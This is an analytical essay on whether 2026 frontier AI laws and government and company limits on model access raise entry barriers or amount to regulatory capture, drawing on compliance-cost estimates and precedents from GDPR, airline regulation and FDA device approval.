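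A developer in the lower tier has few obligations. With each new frontier model, it must publish a short report with details such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses. The model card that most developers already publish meets this requirement. The developer must report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. It must not mislead the public about catastrophic risk or punish employees who report a serious danger.

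Most of the cost falls on large developers, the upper tier under California's law. A large developer must write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. It must review the framework every year and explain any material change within 30 days. Its report on each model must summarise the risk assessments and outside evaluators' role in them. It must also send the state a summary of any risks found in its internal use of the models, normally every three months, and give employees an anonymous way to raise concerns. California does not require an outside audit or prior permission to train or release a model.

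New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, is now very similar to California's law. The governor signed it in December 2025 and an amended version in March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027 (Pozza, Scott and White 2026). According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, the amendment defines a large developer by California's $500 million revenue test instead of by computing, and cuts the maximum penalties by nine-tenths, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. A start-up that spends heavily on training before it has many customers is better off under the revenue test, so in this respect the amendment favoured newcomers.

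The New York State Senate's amending bill, *S. 8828*, leaves some differences from California's law. Developers have 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California. A large developer must file a statement of its owners, addresses and contacts every two years, and may not operate a frontier model in New York without one. The statement requires no information about the model's safety, so any honest company can complete it. Large developers also share the running costs of the state office that administers the act. The smallest covered company would pay as much as Google if the state divided those costs equally, but very little if it divided them by revenue.

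New York's civil penalty clause names only large developers, and the act exempts accredited New York universities doing academic research. A business that only uses, hosts or builds on other companies' models is not a frontier developer, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains, so the definition excludes nearly every company that uses AI.

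Neither law would put the hypothetical $20 million start-up in its upper tier. But the laws may make compliance cheaper for the incumbents than for the next company to reach $500 million in sales. Lawmakers in both states observed that the major developers had already adopted safety frameworks voluntarily. Those companies mostly have to continue their existing practices, while a newly covered company has to build the same system from scratch. Salop and Scheffman's theory would predict this pattern, although a company with $500 million in sales can presumably afford to write a safety framework.

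### What compliance costs

Public estimates of compliance costs are few and rough. Belfield argues that a developer's capacity to handle regulation grows with its resources, and that the proposed risk assessments would add little burden because companies already plan and check expensive training runs carefully. On that view, compliance is a small fraction of the cost of development. Belfield infers this from the size of training budgets, not from measured compliance costs.

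In *How much might AI legislation cost in the U.S.?* (2025), Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute had language models read several bills and estimate the hours of compliance work each would create. For the RAISE Act as then drafted, the estimates ranged from roughly 1,100 to 2,800 hours in the first year, or the work of about half to nearly one and a half full-time employees. At an assumed $200 an hour, 2,800 hours would cost $560,000. That is 0.11 percent of revenue for a company with $500 million in revenue and about 11 percent for a hypothetical company with $5 million.

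This estimate deserves only modest trust because language models made it from a draft bill, and it counts staff hours but not outside evaluators' fees or the computing used in tests. But the true cost would have to be nine times the estimate before any covered company paid 1 percent of its revenue. California's law is similar enough to New York's that a company could reuse much of the work, so complying with both should not double the cost.

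The cost of complying with the European Union's AI Act is harder to estimate. The Act requires developers of general-purpose models to document them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. It presumes that a model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations carries "systemic risk", and the developer of such a model must also evaluate it, manage its risks, report serious incidents and protect it from theft. The Act has no $500 million revenue exemption, so a small company that crossed the threshold would have to meet all of these requirements.

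The European Commission's 2021 impact assessment did not estimate the cost of the AI Act's duties on general-purpose models, because legislators added them to the bill later. The nearest official figures concern a separate part of the Act, for "high-risk" uses such as screening job applicants. A study for the Commission led by Andrea Renda of the Centre for European Policy Studies estimated that a company without a quality-management system would pay €193,000 to €330,000 to set one up and €71,400 a year to maintain it. Those sums could hurt a business with €2 million in sales but are trivial for a frontier developer. A frontier developer's tests are much more demanding than the paperwork in that study, however, so the figures don't show what the general-purpose duties cost.

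Security may be the largest future cost. Belfield notes that the research organisation RAND has defined five levels of protection for AI models and that in 2024 no company had reached the third, which is meant to stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees. The California and New York laws only require large developers to describe their security. Complying with a law that required protection against foreign intelligence services would cost far more than publishing a framework, and much of the expense would be the same for small and large developers.

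Auditing could be cheap or expensive depending on who is allowed to do it. *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) describes a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress and that leaked in October 2026. The bill would require third-party evaluators but let them certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI expects evaluators to compete by offering the least troublesome audit at the lowest price. That would keep compliance costs low for small developers but make the audits close to worthless. A stricter system would protect the public better but cost more, which would strengthen the claim of regulatory capture.

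### How far the cost of computing already limits the field

The Carnegie Endowment (2025) estimated that a frontier system cost hundreds of millions or billions of dollars and that five to ten American firms produced them. Licensing was not the reason the number was so small. Ben Cottier and colleagues, in *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (2024), estimated that the cost of the largest training runs had grown about 2.4-fold a year since 2016. Research staff accounted for 29 to 49 percent of the cost of developing the models they examined in detail.

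Chip rental prices give a rough dollar equivalent for the legal thresholds. An Nvidia H100 chip can do about 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second. If it achieves 40 percent of that in practice, it performs about 1.4 × 10<sup>18</sup> operations an hour. At a rental price of $2 an hour, a training run costs about $14 million for 10<sup>25</sup> operations, $140 million for 10<sup>26</sup> and $1.4 billion for 10<sup>27</sup>. Newer chips lower these figures, while failed runs, staff and data raise the real total.

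A company that crosses the California and New York threshold has probably spent over $100 million on computing for one model. If compliance costs $560,000, the law adds less than half a percent to that. A hypothetical compliance cost of $5 million would add only about 3.6 percent. A company with less than $500 million in revenue would only have to file the lower tier's short report and incident notices.

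Investors have been willing to pay these entry costs. Thinking Machines Lab, a start-up founded by OpenAI's former chief technology officer Mira Murati, raised about $2 billion in July 2025, before it had released a product. Anthropic raised $13 billion that September. A rule that cost each company $5 million would have used 0.25 percent of what Thinking Machines Lab raised and 0.04 percent of what Anthropic raised. The start-up's share is about six times as large, which is consistent with the fixed-cost argument, but it is hard to believe that any investor would have declined to invest because of it.

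The barrier is much lower for models slightly behind the frontier. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, reported that the final training run of its V3 model in late 2024 would have cost about $5.6 million in rented chips, excluding earlier research and experiments. A standard rule of thumb estimates the computation used in training by multiplying six by the number of parameters in use and the number of pieces of text processed. For V3 that gives 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or about 3.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, which is about a third of the European threshold and a thirtieth of the Californian one.

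For a developer like that, a $5 million compliance bill would nearly double the cost of the final run. The fixed-cost argument is strong in such cases, but the American laws impose nothing on these developers. Computing costs explain the small number of leading developers better than any existing regulation does, but a rule that also covered efficient followers could shut out companies that can afford the computing.

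### Sacks's small custom models

In a post on 30 November 2026, quoted by VandeHei and Allen, Sacks complained that the rules Amodei wanted would impose "fixed costs that big labs can absorb", and that absorbing them is easiest for a lab that sells only one family of models. If some duties apply to each model separately, a firm with m models pays F + m × f, where F is the cost that doesn't depend on the number of models and f is the cost per model. A business that sells many specialised models then suffers most.

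Suppose each model needs a $50,000 assessment. A large developer that releases ten models a year pays $500,000. A software company that tailors 400 models for clients and charges $100,000 for each has $40 million in revenue and pays $20 million for assessments. No such company could survive that cost, but it would have to pay it only if a law counted every tailored model as a new frontier model.

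The state laws don't appear to cover a company that only adapts someone else's frontier model, for example for a hospital or a bank. SB 53 defines a frontier developer as a person who has used, or intends to use, more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train the model. That total includes later fine-tuning as well as the original run, but the natural reading is that the company doing the fine-tuning must have used that much computing itself. New York copied the definition. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines have a similar effect. They generally treat a company that modifies someone else's model as its provider only if the modification takes more than a third of the original computing.

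In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Anthropic proposed a lower compute threshold. Its rules would apply to models trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations by companies that either earn over $500 million from AI or spend over $1 billion on AI research and development. According to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026), Sacks objected that leading models take about 10<sup>27</sup> operations, a hundred times more, so the compute threshold would cover developers of much less capable systems.

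He is right that 10<sup>25</sup> no longer marks the frontier. By June 2025, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI models, had identified more than 30 models above that level from 12 developers. By the calculation above, a training run of that size costs about $14 million in computing, which a well-funded start-up can afford. If compute were the only test, the rule would cover more companies as chips improved.

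The June framework also has a company-size test, and its rules apply only to companies that meet both that test and the compute test. A company with $40 million in revenue and a $30 million research budget would fall outside the rules however many models it trained. The firms that Sacks describes, with many small models for business customers, would mostly meet neither test.

Some fast-growing companies outside the usual list of frontier developers might pass the thresholds. Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, said in November 2025 that its annualised revenue had passed $1 billion, and it trains its own coding models. If one of those models exceeded 10<sup>25</sup> operations, Anysphere would owe the same duties as OpenAI. It could fairly call that an unnecessary burden if the model were only good at editing software. But a compliance cost of $5 million would be at most half a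 percent of that revenue, so it would be unlikely to ruin the company.

Under the research-spending test in Anthropic's proposal, a start-up that raised several billion dollars and spent $1 billion a year on research would be covered before it sold anything. California's SB 53 would leave it in the lower tier until its revenue passed $500 million. There is a good safety reason to cover it earlier, since a model can be dangerous before it earns money. A compliance cost of $5 million would be 0.5 percent of the start-up's research budget.

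Sacks had made a more careful version of the argument in October, about the leaked Anthropic draft. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reproduces part of his post, in which he allowed that some of the bill's ideas might be reasonable for true frontier companies but warned that it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". That depends on whether the final text keeps the company-size tests alongside the compute threshold. Even if it does, a fixed dollar figure will cover more companies as the industry grows.

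Regular review could prevent some of this drift. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) notes that California's Department of Technology must advise the legislature every year on whether to update the definitions. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, Anthropic also wants its own thresholds to be reviewed at least yearly and eventually based on measured capability instead of compute, because the compute needed for a dangerous model will probably fall.

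That last point is the best support for Sacks's worry, though for a reason he doesn't give. If a $10 million training run can one day produce a model that helps someone make a biological weapon, an exemption for small developers will stop making sense. California's lawmakers wrote into SB 53 that smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may come to pose catastrophic risks and that further legislation may then be needed. That legislation would put compliance costs on firms that can't easily pay them, and lawmakers would have to choose between open competition and safety, which they mostly don't have to do under the laws of 2026.

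### What fixed costs did to other industries

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation, or GDPR, took effect on 25 May 2018 and is the best-studied recent case of a technology rule that applied to companies of every size. For *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022), Rebecca Janssen and colleagues followed 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. About a third of the available apps left the store after the regulation took effect, and the number of new apps fell by half in the following quarters.

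Janssen and colleagues then modeled how developers decide to enter the market and how users choose among apps. They estimated that GDPR lowered both app use and consumers' benefit from apps by about a third in the long run, before counting any gain in privacy. The fall in entry matters more than the loss of existing apps, because many abandoned apps had few users, while some of the apps that nobody built might have become popular. However, the evidence relies largely on timing. GDPR applied to any app with European users, so there was no large unaffected group for comparison, and other changes in the store at about the same time could account for part of the fall.

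App development costs far less than training a frontier model. A developer pays Google a one-off fee of $25 to publish in the store, and many apps are made by one person. Entry costs are close to zero, so almost any compliance cost is large by comparison. GDPR also gave small firms few exemptions. The result is therefore useful evidence of what would happen if legislators imposed audits on hobbyists who adapt small models, but much weaker evidence about a law that starts at 10<sup>26</sup> operations and $500 million.

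GDPR also changed which suppliers websites chose. In *Privacy and Market Concentration* (2023), Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg tracked the outside technology vendors, such as advertising and analytics services, that more than 27,000 leading websites used before and after the regulation took effect. A week after enforcement began, websites' use of vendors for EU visitors had fallen by 15 percent. Sites were more likely to keep the biggest vendors, and concentration among vendors rose by 17 percent on a standard index, the sum of squared market shares. Google and Facebook gained most in relative terms.

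In this case the large companies gained because websites cut back on suppliers and kept those they found most useful or trusted most to obey the law. No vendor had to go bankrupt over compliance costs for this to happen. The same could happen in AI even with a generous exemption for small developers. A hospital that wants proof of safety may choose a model with a published framework and outside assessments over one from a start-up that the law exempts from both. The start-up might then take on those duties and their cost voluntarily to win the customer.

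By the end of 2018, overall vendor use and concentration had returned to roughly their earlier levels, but the increase in concentration lasted in advertising, which regulators scrutinized most. Since the effect faded where enforcement seemed weak, a study of the first few months after an AI law takes effect could exaggerate the lasting change. Studying an unenforced law would also reveal little about the cost of an enforced one.

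In *The Cost of Regulatory Compliance in the United States* (2023), Francesco Trebbi, Miao Ben Zhang and Michael Simkovic estimated how much of the wage bill went to people doing compliance work for American regulations of all kinds. They combined records of the occupations in each workplace with descriptions of the tasks in each occupation. The average share between 2002 and 2014 was 1.34 percent.

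Trebbi, Zhang and Simkovic found that the share of wages spent on compliance rises with size until about 500 employees, then falls. If compliance were a pure fixed cost, the share would be highest at the smallest workplaces. Exemptions and lighter enforcement for small firms could explain the rise, and economies of scale could explain the fall once firms are large enough to face the full set of rules. The method leaves out businesses that never opened, as well as outside lawyers and consultants, on whom small firms may rely more. It therefore probably understates the burden on small firms, though by how much is hard to tell.

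The curve resembles the invented example with its exemption, where the start-up paid nothing, the $500 million company 1 percent and the giant 0.01 percent. It suggests that the AI developer most burdened relative to its size would be one with perhaps $600 million in revenue and a model close to the best, since it would have to meet the same duties as OpenAI with a small fraction of OpenAI's income. If compliance costs such a company the $560,000 that follows from Rinehart's upper estimate, that is less than 0.1 percent of its revenue. If new laws add tight security, embedded evaluators and a wait between models, its costs could reach tens of millions of dollars a year, and $30 million would be 5 percent of its revenue.

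## Licences and government lists of approved users

An official can refuse a company a licence however much it is willing to spend, whereas a company that can afford a compliance cost can pay it and enter the market. The official can also take a year to answer, and a start-up may run out of money while it waits.

A licence to release a model adds q, the chance of approval, to the earlier rule that expected profit must exceed the costs of entry and compliance. The firm has to build the model before it learns the answer, so the condition becomes:

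q × π > E + F

Suppose a model costs $100 million to build, needs $5 million of compliance work and would earn $150 million if released. It is worth building if no licence is required. If release requires a licence, investors need at least a 70 percent chance of approval to break even. A newcomer with a 60 percent chance doesn't start, while an incumbent with a 95 percent chance goes ahead, although both face the same rule and the same costs. A licence to train would deter newcomers less, because a refusal would come before the firm had spent most of the $100 million.

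Firms also have a reason to compete for official favour. In this example, raising q by ten percentage points is worth $15 million, so a firm might sensibly hire former officials, open a Washington office or keep quiet about policies it dislikes, even though none of these makes its model safer.

### Forty years without a new national airline

The Civil Aeronautics Board, Stigler's example of closed entry, shows how far a regulator can go in keeping out new companies. *How Airline Markets Work…or Do They?* (Borenstein and Rose, 2014) traces the Board to the Depression, when airlines and officials both wanted government coordination in place of "destructive competition". The 1938 law let existing airlines keep their routes but required newcomers to show that the public needed their service. The Board applied this test so strictly that no new trunk carrier, or national scheduled airline, entered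 before deregulation in 1978. Over those four decades, air traffic grew by about 15 percent a year, while mergers reduced the sixteen original trunk airlines to eleven.

Existing airlines also needed permission to compete with each other. To join a route, an airline had to show that it would not harm the one already flying it. In 1958, a single airline had at least 90 percent of the traffic on 23 of the 100 largest routes, and two airlines together had that much on another 57. Continental Airlines spent eight years seeking permission to fly between Denver and San Diego and finally sued the Board, according to *Economic Regulation of the Commercial Aviation Sector* (Navasarkian, 2022).

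The Board also used profitable new routes to rescue airlines in financial trouble and to reward those that had agreed to serve unprofitable towns. An airline's growth therefore depended on the Board's view of it as well as on passenger demand.

Airlines that flew within one state did not need the Board's permission. In 1965 one of them, Pacific Southwest Airlines, charged $11.43 between Los Angeles and San Francisco. The lowest fare between Boston and Washington, a regulated route only 59 miles longer and flown with the same type of aircraft, was $24.65. Borenstein and Rose also cite an estimate that regulated fares in 1968 were between 20 and nearly 100 percent above competitive costs.

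The protected airlines did not earn unusual profits from this. Since they could not compete on price, they competed by flying more often, and by the early 1970s more than half of their seats were empty. Most airlines still opposed deregulation (Peterson, 2018, *Impacts of Airline Deregulation*). A closed market can evidently cost customers a lot without making the companies in it rich, and those companies may defend it anyway.

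The 1978 act removed the legal barrier to new airlines, and many started within two years, nearly all of them selling cheap tickets. A lot of them later failed or merged, and Peterson describes the modern industry as an oligopoly with few start-ups.

The effect of deregulation on fares is hard to establish. After inflation, the average price per passenger mile fell by 2.0 percent a year in the decade after 1978, but by 2.1 percent a year in the decade before. Borenstein and Rose therefore compare fares in 2011 with what the Board's old cost formula would have produced. Actual fares were 26 percent lower, which implies that passengers saved about $31 billion that year. However, the formula assumes that planes are 55 percent full, and adjusting it to the 2011 figure of 83 percent eliminates the saving. That adjustment is too large if deregulation helped fill the planes, which it probably did,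 because California's unregulated flights were already over 70 percent full in the early 1960s. The California fares are better evidence of the harm from regulation than the trend after 1978.

The columnist Erick Erickson applied the example to AI in *Against AI regulatory capture* (The Alpena News, 2026). He wrote that the airlines had captured the Board and predicted that, if Congress created an approval process based on model size, Anthropic would pass and start-ups would not. But the Board existed to protect airlines from competition, whereas an agency whose only duty was to test models for dangerous abilities could not lawfully reject a newcomer for threatening OpenAI's sales.

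The Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft and regulates how airlines operate, is a closer precedent for an AI safety licence. Congress kept those safety controls when it ended the Civil Aeronautics Board's control over which airlines could enter the market, and new airlines started under them in 1979 and 1980. So a safety regulator can leave a market open to new companies, at least where it knows what a safe product looks like. There is not yet an equally settled standard for frontier models.

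### First and later entrants in medical devices

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has to approve high-risk medical devices before companies can sell them. In *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty* (2017), Ariel Stern examined whether the burden of approval falls mainly on the first company with a new kind of device or on those that come later. Stern compared the first company in each new product category with the second, using approvals from 1977 to 2007.

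The pioneers spent 34 percent longer in the approval process than followers, a difference of 7.2 months, which implies about 28 months for a pioneer and 21 for a follower. By Stern's rough calculation, the delay cost at least 7 percent of the total expense of bringing a new high-risk device to market. Earlier studies of drugs had instead found that the regulatory process favoured early movers.

The novelty of the technology explained little of the difference in approval times. The FDA shortened approval times by publishing objective guidelines on what it wanted to see. Citing an early version of the study, FDAnews reported reductions of about 6.6 months for drug-coated stents, 5.5 for other stents in blood vessels, 4.9 for catheter ablation devices and 2.8 for heart valves. Reviewers may also have become faster with practice, although some later heart defibrillators were delayed even after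 the FDA had years of experience with such devices.

These results suggest that requiring approval does not always protect the leading company. The first company to apply waits longer because the regulator is still uncertain how to assess its product, and in frontier AI that company is usually an incumbent. A later developer might benefit from tests that an AI equivalent of the FDA had already developed for Anthropic's or OpenAI's models. But Stern also found that small firms were less likely to be pioneers, as one would expect if a long wait is hardest on firms with little money. A licence could therefore slow the leaders and still discourage a start-up from trying to overtake them.

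*Regulating the Innovators* (Rogers, 2025) measured what happened when the FDA relaxed its requirements for established types of medical device. It compared the affected types with similar ones whose rules stayed the same or changed later. One group moved from Class III, which generally requires clinical evidence, to Class II, where a company usually shows that its device is equivalent to one already on sale. In a survey of mostly young firms, the Class III route cost $75 million on average and the Class II route $24 million.

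After that change, the number of firms submitting a device for the first time rose by 600 percent. Entry into these product types by established device makers increased fivefold. Smaller and less experienced firms accounted for the largest gains in innovation. For devices that moved from Class II to Class I, which generally requires only registration, first-time entry rose by 72 percent, while entry by established firms did not change. Prices for medical procedures using those devices fell by 32 percent.

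This is much stronger evidence that requiring approval deters newcomers than anything available for AI. Serious injuries and malfunctions did not rise significantly after the first kind of change, and they fell after the second. Rogers attributes the fall partly to lawsuits, because Class I manufacturers could no longer defend themselves in court by pointing to FDA clearance. But these were mature products with known faults. Rogers warns that relaxing review while engineers are still discovering how a device fails can increase risk, and frontier models are at that earlier stage.

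### Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own users

A company, Anthropic, drew up the first important list of approved AI users in 2026. On 7 April it announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered too dangerous to release generally because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) named eleven outside partners, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the security firms CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access.

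Anthropic said the model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. The partners were meant to fix such flaws before attackers got a comparable tool. Simon Willison, an independent software developer, thought this reasoning was sound and published a post that day titled *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (Willison, 2026).

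The list also had commercial value. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free usage, after which partners would pay $25 per million tokens (pieces of text) they sent to the model and $125 per million it produced. CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks could learn to use the best available model while smaller competitors could not. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) describes access to models as a new source of competitive advantage in the security business, alongside talent, data and infrastructure.

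On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, many of them in power, water and healthcare. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the first partners had already found over 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws. On 9 June the company publicly released Fable 5, a model of the same class with safeguards that blocked most cybersecurity work. The original partners had a nine-week head start over the public, and a longer one over security firms that needed the blocked abilities. In October Anthropic opened a three-tier programme through which security professionals could apply for those abilities.

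OpenAI took a more open approach. It released GPT-5.5 to the public in April with ordinary safeguards. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) sets out two further levels of access. Security professionals who passed identity checks got a version that refused fewer requests, and on 7 May a limited group of critical-infrastructure defenders got GPT-5.5-Cyber, a more permissive version for tasks such as simulated attacks. OpenAI said it needed to know who was using the models and on whose systems, because the same abilities help both attackers and defenders.

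Being left off this list mattered less than being left off Anthropic's. OpenAI said that GPT-5.5-Cyber was meant to refuse fewer requests than GPT-5.5, not to be much more capable, and that the middle level was enough for most defensive work. The partners it quoted included Cisco, Intel and the security firms SentinelOne and Snyk.

OpenAI's launch also shows that a restricted model's lead may be short. Axios' *OpenAI makes its Mythos rival more widely available to cyber defenders* (2026) reports that Britain's AI Security Institute had found that Mythos completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company in three runs out of ten and GPT-5.5 in two. With so few runs, that is close to a tie, and the result came about a month after Anthropic announced Mythos. While Anthropic limited its best model to some 50 organisations, OpenAI was selling a nearly equal one to everyone, although with safeguards.

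### The order of 12 June

Three days after Anthropic released Fable 5, the Commerce Department ordered the company to stop all foreign nationals from using it and Mythos 5, a less restricted version. The order covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality in the roughly 90 minutes that Quartz says it had, so it disabled both models for everyone. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, calls this the first known American use of export controls against a particular frontier model.

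The stated reason was national security. Officials feared that hostile users could "jailbreak" the models, meaning get around their safeguards. Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, had raised the warning. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that Amazon called officials the night before the order with a report showing how it had jailbroken the models. The administration said Anthropic had not taken the concern seriously.

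In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic replied that the technique had revealed only a few minor, already known flaws, which other public models, including GPT-5.5, could find without a jailbreak. It said that recalling models for such a reason would "essentially halt all new model deployments" across the industry. That may be an overstatement. But OpenAI's model stayed on sale, so if Anthropic was right about the technique, the order did little to keep attackers from finding such flaws.

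Two weeks later, on 26 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick allowed Mythos 5 to return for organisations named in an annex to a letter. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that Lutnick kept the right to change the list "at any time". According to Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, the list contained more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. Wingrove and Metz (2026) report in *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* that about 200 firms had been using Mythos through Project Glasswing before the order. The government's list was therefore about half as long as the company's, and it left out partners based abroad.

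The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day, after 19 days offline. Anthropic agreed to give federal testers early access to future models and to assign staff to work on the government's concerns.

OpenAI probably gained most from both Anthropic models being offline. On 22 June, while they were unavailable, it released a stronger GPT-5.5-Cyber and began letting approved security vendors build its models into their products. Approved organisations had mostly used the models on their own systems until then, according to Axios' *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model* (2026). OpenAI may have planned the launch long before, but customers who needed an advanced cyber model that week had one fewer supplier.

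### GPT-5.6 and the government's approved customers

OpenAI also faced restrictions on 26 June, the day Lutnick signed the letter on Mythos 5. The White House offices for cyber policy and for science and technology had asked the company to restrict its next model, GPT-5.6. Axios's *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* cites a source who said the government intervened because the model had "Mythos-like" abilities and officials wanted to be sure of its safeguards. The voluntary testing system that President Trump had ordered on 2 June was not ready.

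About 20 organisations got access at first. OpenAI proposed names and the government responded to them, a process Altman called approval "customer by customer". Neither OpenAI nor the government published the list, and *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* notes that OpenAI would not disclose what kinds of organisations were on it. OpenAI described its cooperation as voluntary but said it did not want this kind of process to become the long-term default.

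GPT-5.6 opened to everyone on 9 July, 13 days later. Roytburg and Nolan (2026) report in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* that OpenAI had planned two more weeks of human safety testing before the general launch, so the government may have caused only part of that delay. Altman said the company had made "many changes" during the talks but did not say what they were.

The approved customers' official head start was short compared with what OpenAI already gave favoured testers. In Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool*, Pietro Schirano, who runs the start-up MagicPath AI, says he tested the model for months. Rival developers also had little time to take advantage of GPT-5.6's limited availability. Fable 5 was back on sale for eight days before GPT-5.6 became generally available, and Meta and SpaceXAI both released updated models the week it launched.

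| Limit in 2026 | Who wanted it | Who had access | Who went without | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, 7 April | Anthropic | About 50 organisations, then about 200 | The public and most security firms | Nine weeks until a safeguarded version came out |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, 7 May | OpenAI | Vetted defenders of critical infrastructure | Others, who could use or apply for more restricted versions | Still only for vetted users on 22 June |
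| Fable 5 and Mythos 5, 12 June | Commerce Department, after Amazon's warning | Nobody | All customers | 14 days for Mythos 5, 19 for Fable 5 |
| Mythos 5, 26 June | Commerce Department | Over 100 American organisations | Foreign partners and unlisted American ones | Four days until the controls ended |
| GPT-5.6, 26 June | Two White House offices | About 20 organisations | Everyone else | 13 days |

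### What nobody has measured

By early December 2026, nobody had published a measurement of how these limits affected smaller security firms, foreign customers or rival developers. The available evidence consists of complaints and predictions. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* reported that more than a hundred executives from companies including Adobe, Zoom and Google signed a letter against the June order, saying it had taken the best models from defenders and created uncertainty in the market. Vidoc Security, a small vendor, wrote that the shutdown had left some defenders less equipped without weakening any attacker. Neither the executives nor Vidoc gave figures for lost contracts or slower repairs.

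Scientific American warned that sudden withdrawals could push companies abroad towards weaker tools or Chinese systems, and Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026) made a similar point about foreign governments. This is plausible, since a hospital or power company can't easily rely on a product that a foreign official may shut off at short notice, but nobody has counted how many customers have switched.

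Anthropic admitted partners in April and June and opened applications more widely in October, so a researcher could probably measure some of this by comparing security vendors' sales, or how quickly they fixed flaws, before and after each group gained access. The main difficulty is that Anthropic chose organisations with very important software, which were likely to differ from the rest anyway. The government's limits were also so brief that any effect on a firm's yearly results would be hard to see.

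### Whether the limits of 2026 were regulatory capture

Project Glasswing could serve Anthropic's business even if the security reason for it is sound. It gave some of the world's largest software buyers access to the model, with free usage to get started, and advertised how powerful the model was. But it involved no regulation, so it can't be regulatory capture in Carpenter and Moss's sense. A small security firm that lost business to CrowdStrike would have a complaint about Anthropic's market power and might take it to a competition authority.

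Anthropic also gave up a lot by holding the model back. For two months it could not sell its best product to most customers while OpenAI sold a close competitor. It shared the model with Google and Microsoft, which compete with it in AI, and that would be an odd choice if it aimed to exclude rivals.

The June order is a poor example of capture for a different reason. It immediately harmed Anthropic, an incumbent that was preparing to sell shares to the public, and Anthropic objected at once. OpenAI also told the government that it did not want customer-by-customer approval to continue. Neither company's conduct fits Carpenter and Moss's requirement that the industry intended the policy.

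Amazon's role complicates this, because the company develops its own models and its report helped bring about the order. But Amazon also owned part of Anthropic and sold Anthropic's models through its cloud service, so it stood to lose from the shutdown. A sincere security warning would have looked the same, so a claim of capture would need evidence that Amazon meant to hurt a competitor, and none has come out.

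Critics could also point out that Anthropic had publicly asked for the government to have the power to block unsafe releases. Anthropic repeated that request in its objection to the order, but said the power should come from a law with a transparent and fair process. It is consistent to support such a law and object to an order issued without that process. But the episode shows that a company that asks for a licensing power can't count on controlling how officials use it.

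The capture argument is stronger for what came afterwards. Anthropic's co-founder Tom Brown and OpenAI's Altman both dealt directly with Lutnick during the talks. A start-up with a comparable model would struggle to get those meetings. Altman predicted in an interview that the next release would go much more smoothly because OpenAI now understood the process (Smillie, 2026, *Altman says OpenAI made ‘many changes’ during talks with U.S*). Rogers found this kind of advantage in medical devices, where firms with regulatory experience suffered less from strict approval. Limits that the incumbents disliked in June could later protect them from new competitors, even if they never lobbied for that protection.

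### Political favouritism

Even a government that no company has captured can misuse a list of approved users. Officials might favour firms that praise the president, donate money or accept military contracts, and punish those that don't. Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab called the government's improvised use of existing powers "a backdoor licensing regime". Dean Ball, a former Trump administration adviser on AI, complained that the approach had no consistent rules or firm limits on state power. Roytburg and Nolan report that critics worried most about the lack of published criteria and of any way to appeal.

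The government treated Anthropic and OpenAI differently, which gives some grounds for suspicion. Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare, and the Defense Department had then declared it a "supply-chain risk". Anthropic got a binding order with 90 minutes' notice, while OpenAI, which had better relations with the administration, got a request and could discuss which customers to admit. According to Bove, officials had also asked Anthropic to withdraw Fable voluntarily before ordering it to, and Amodei had resisted.

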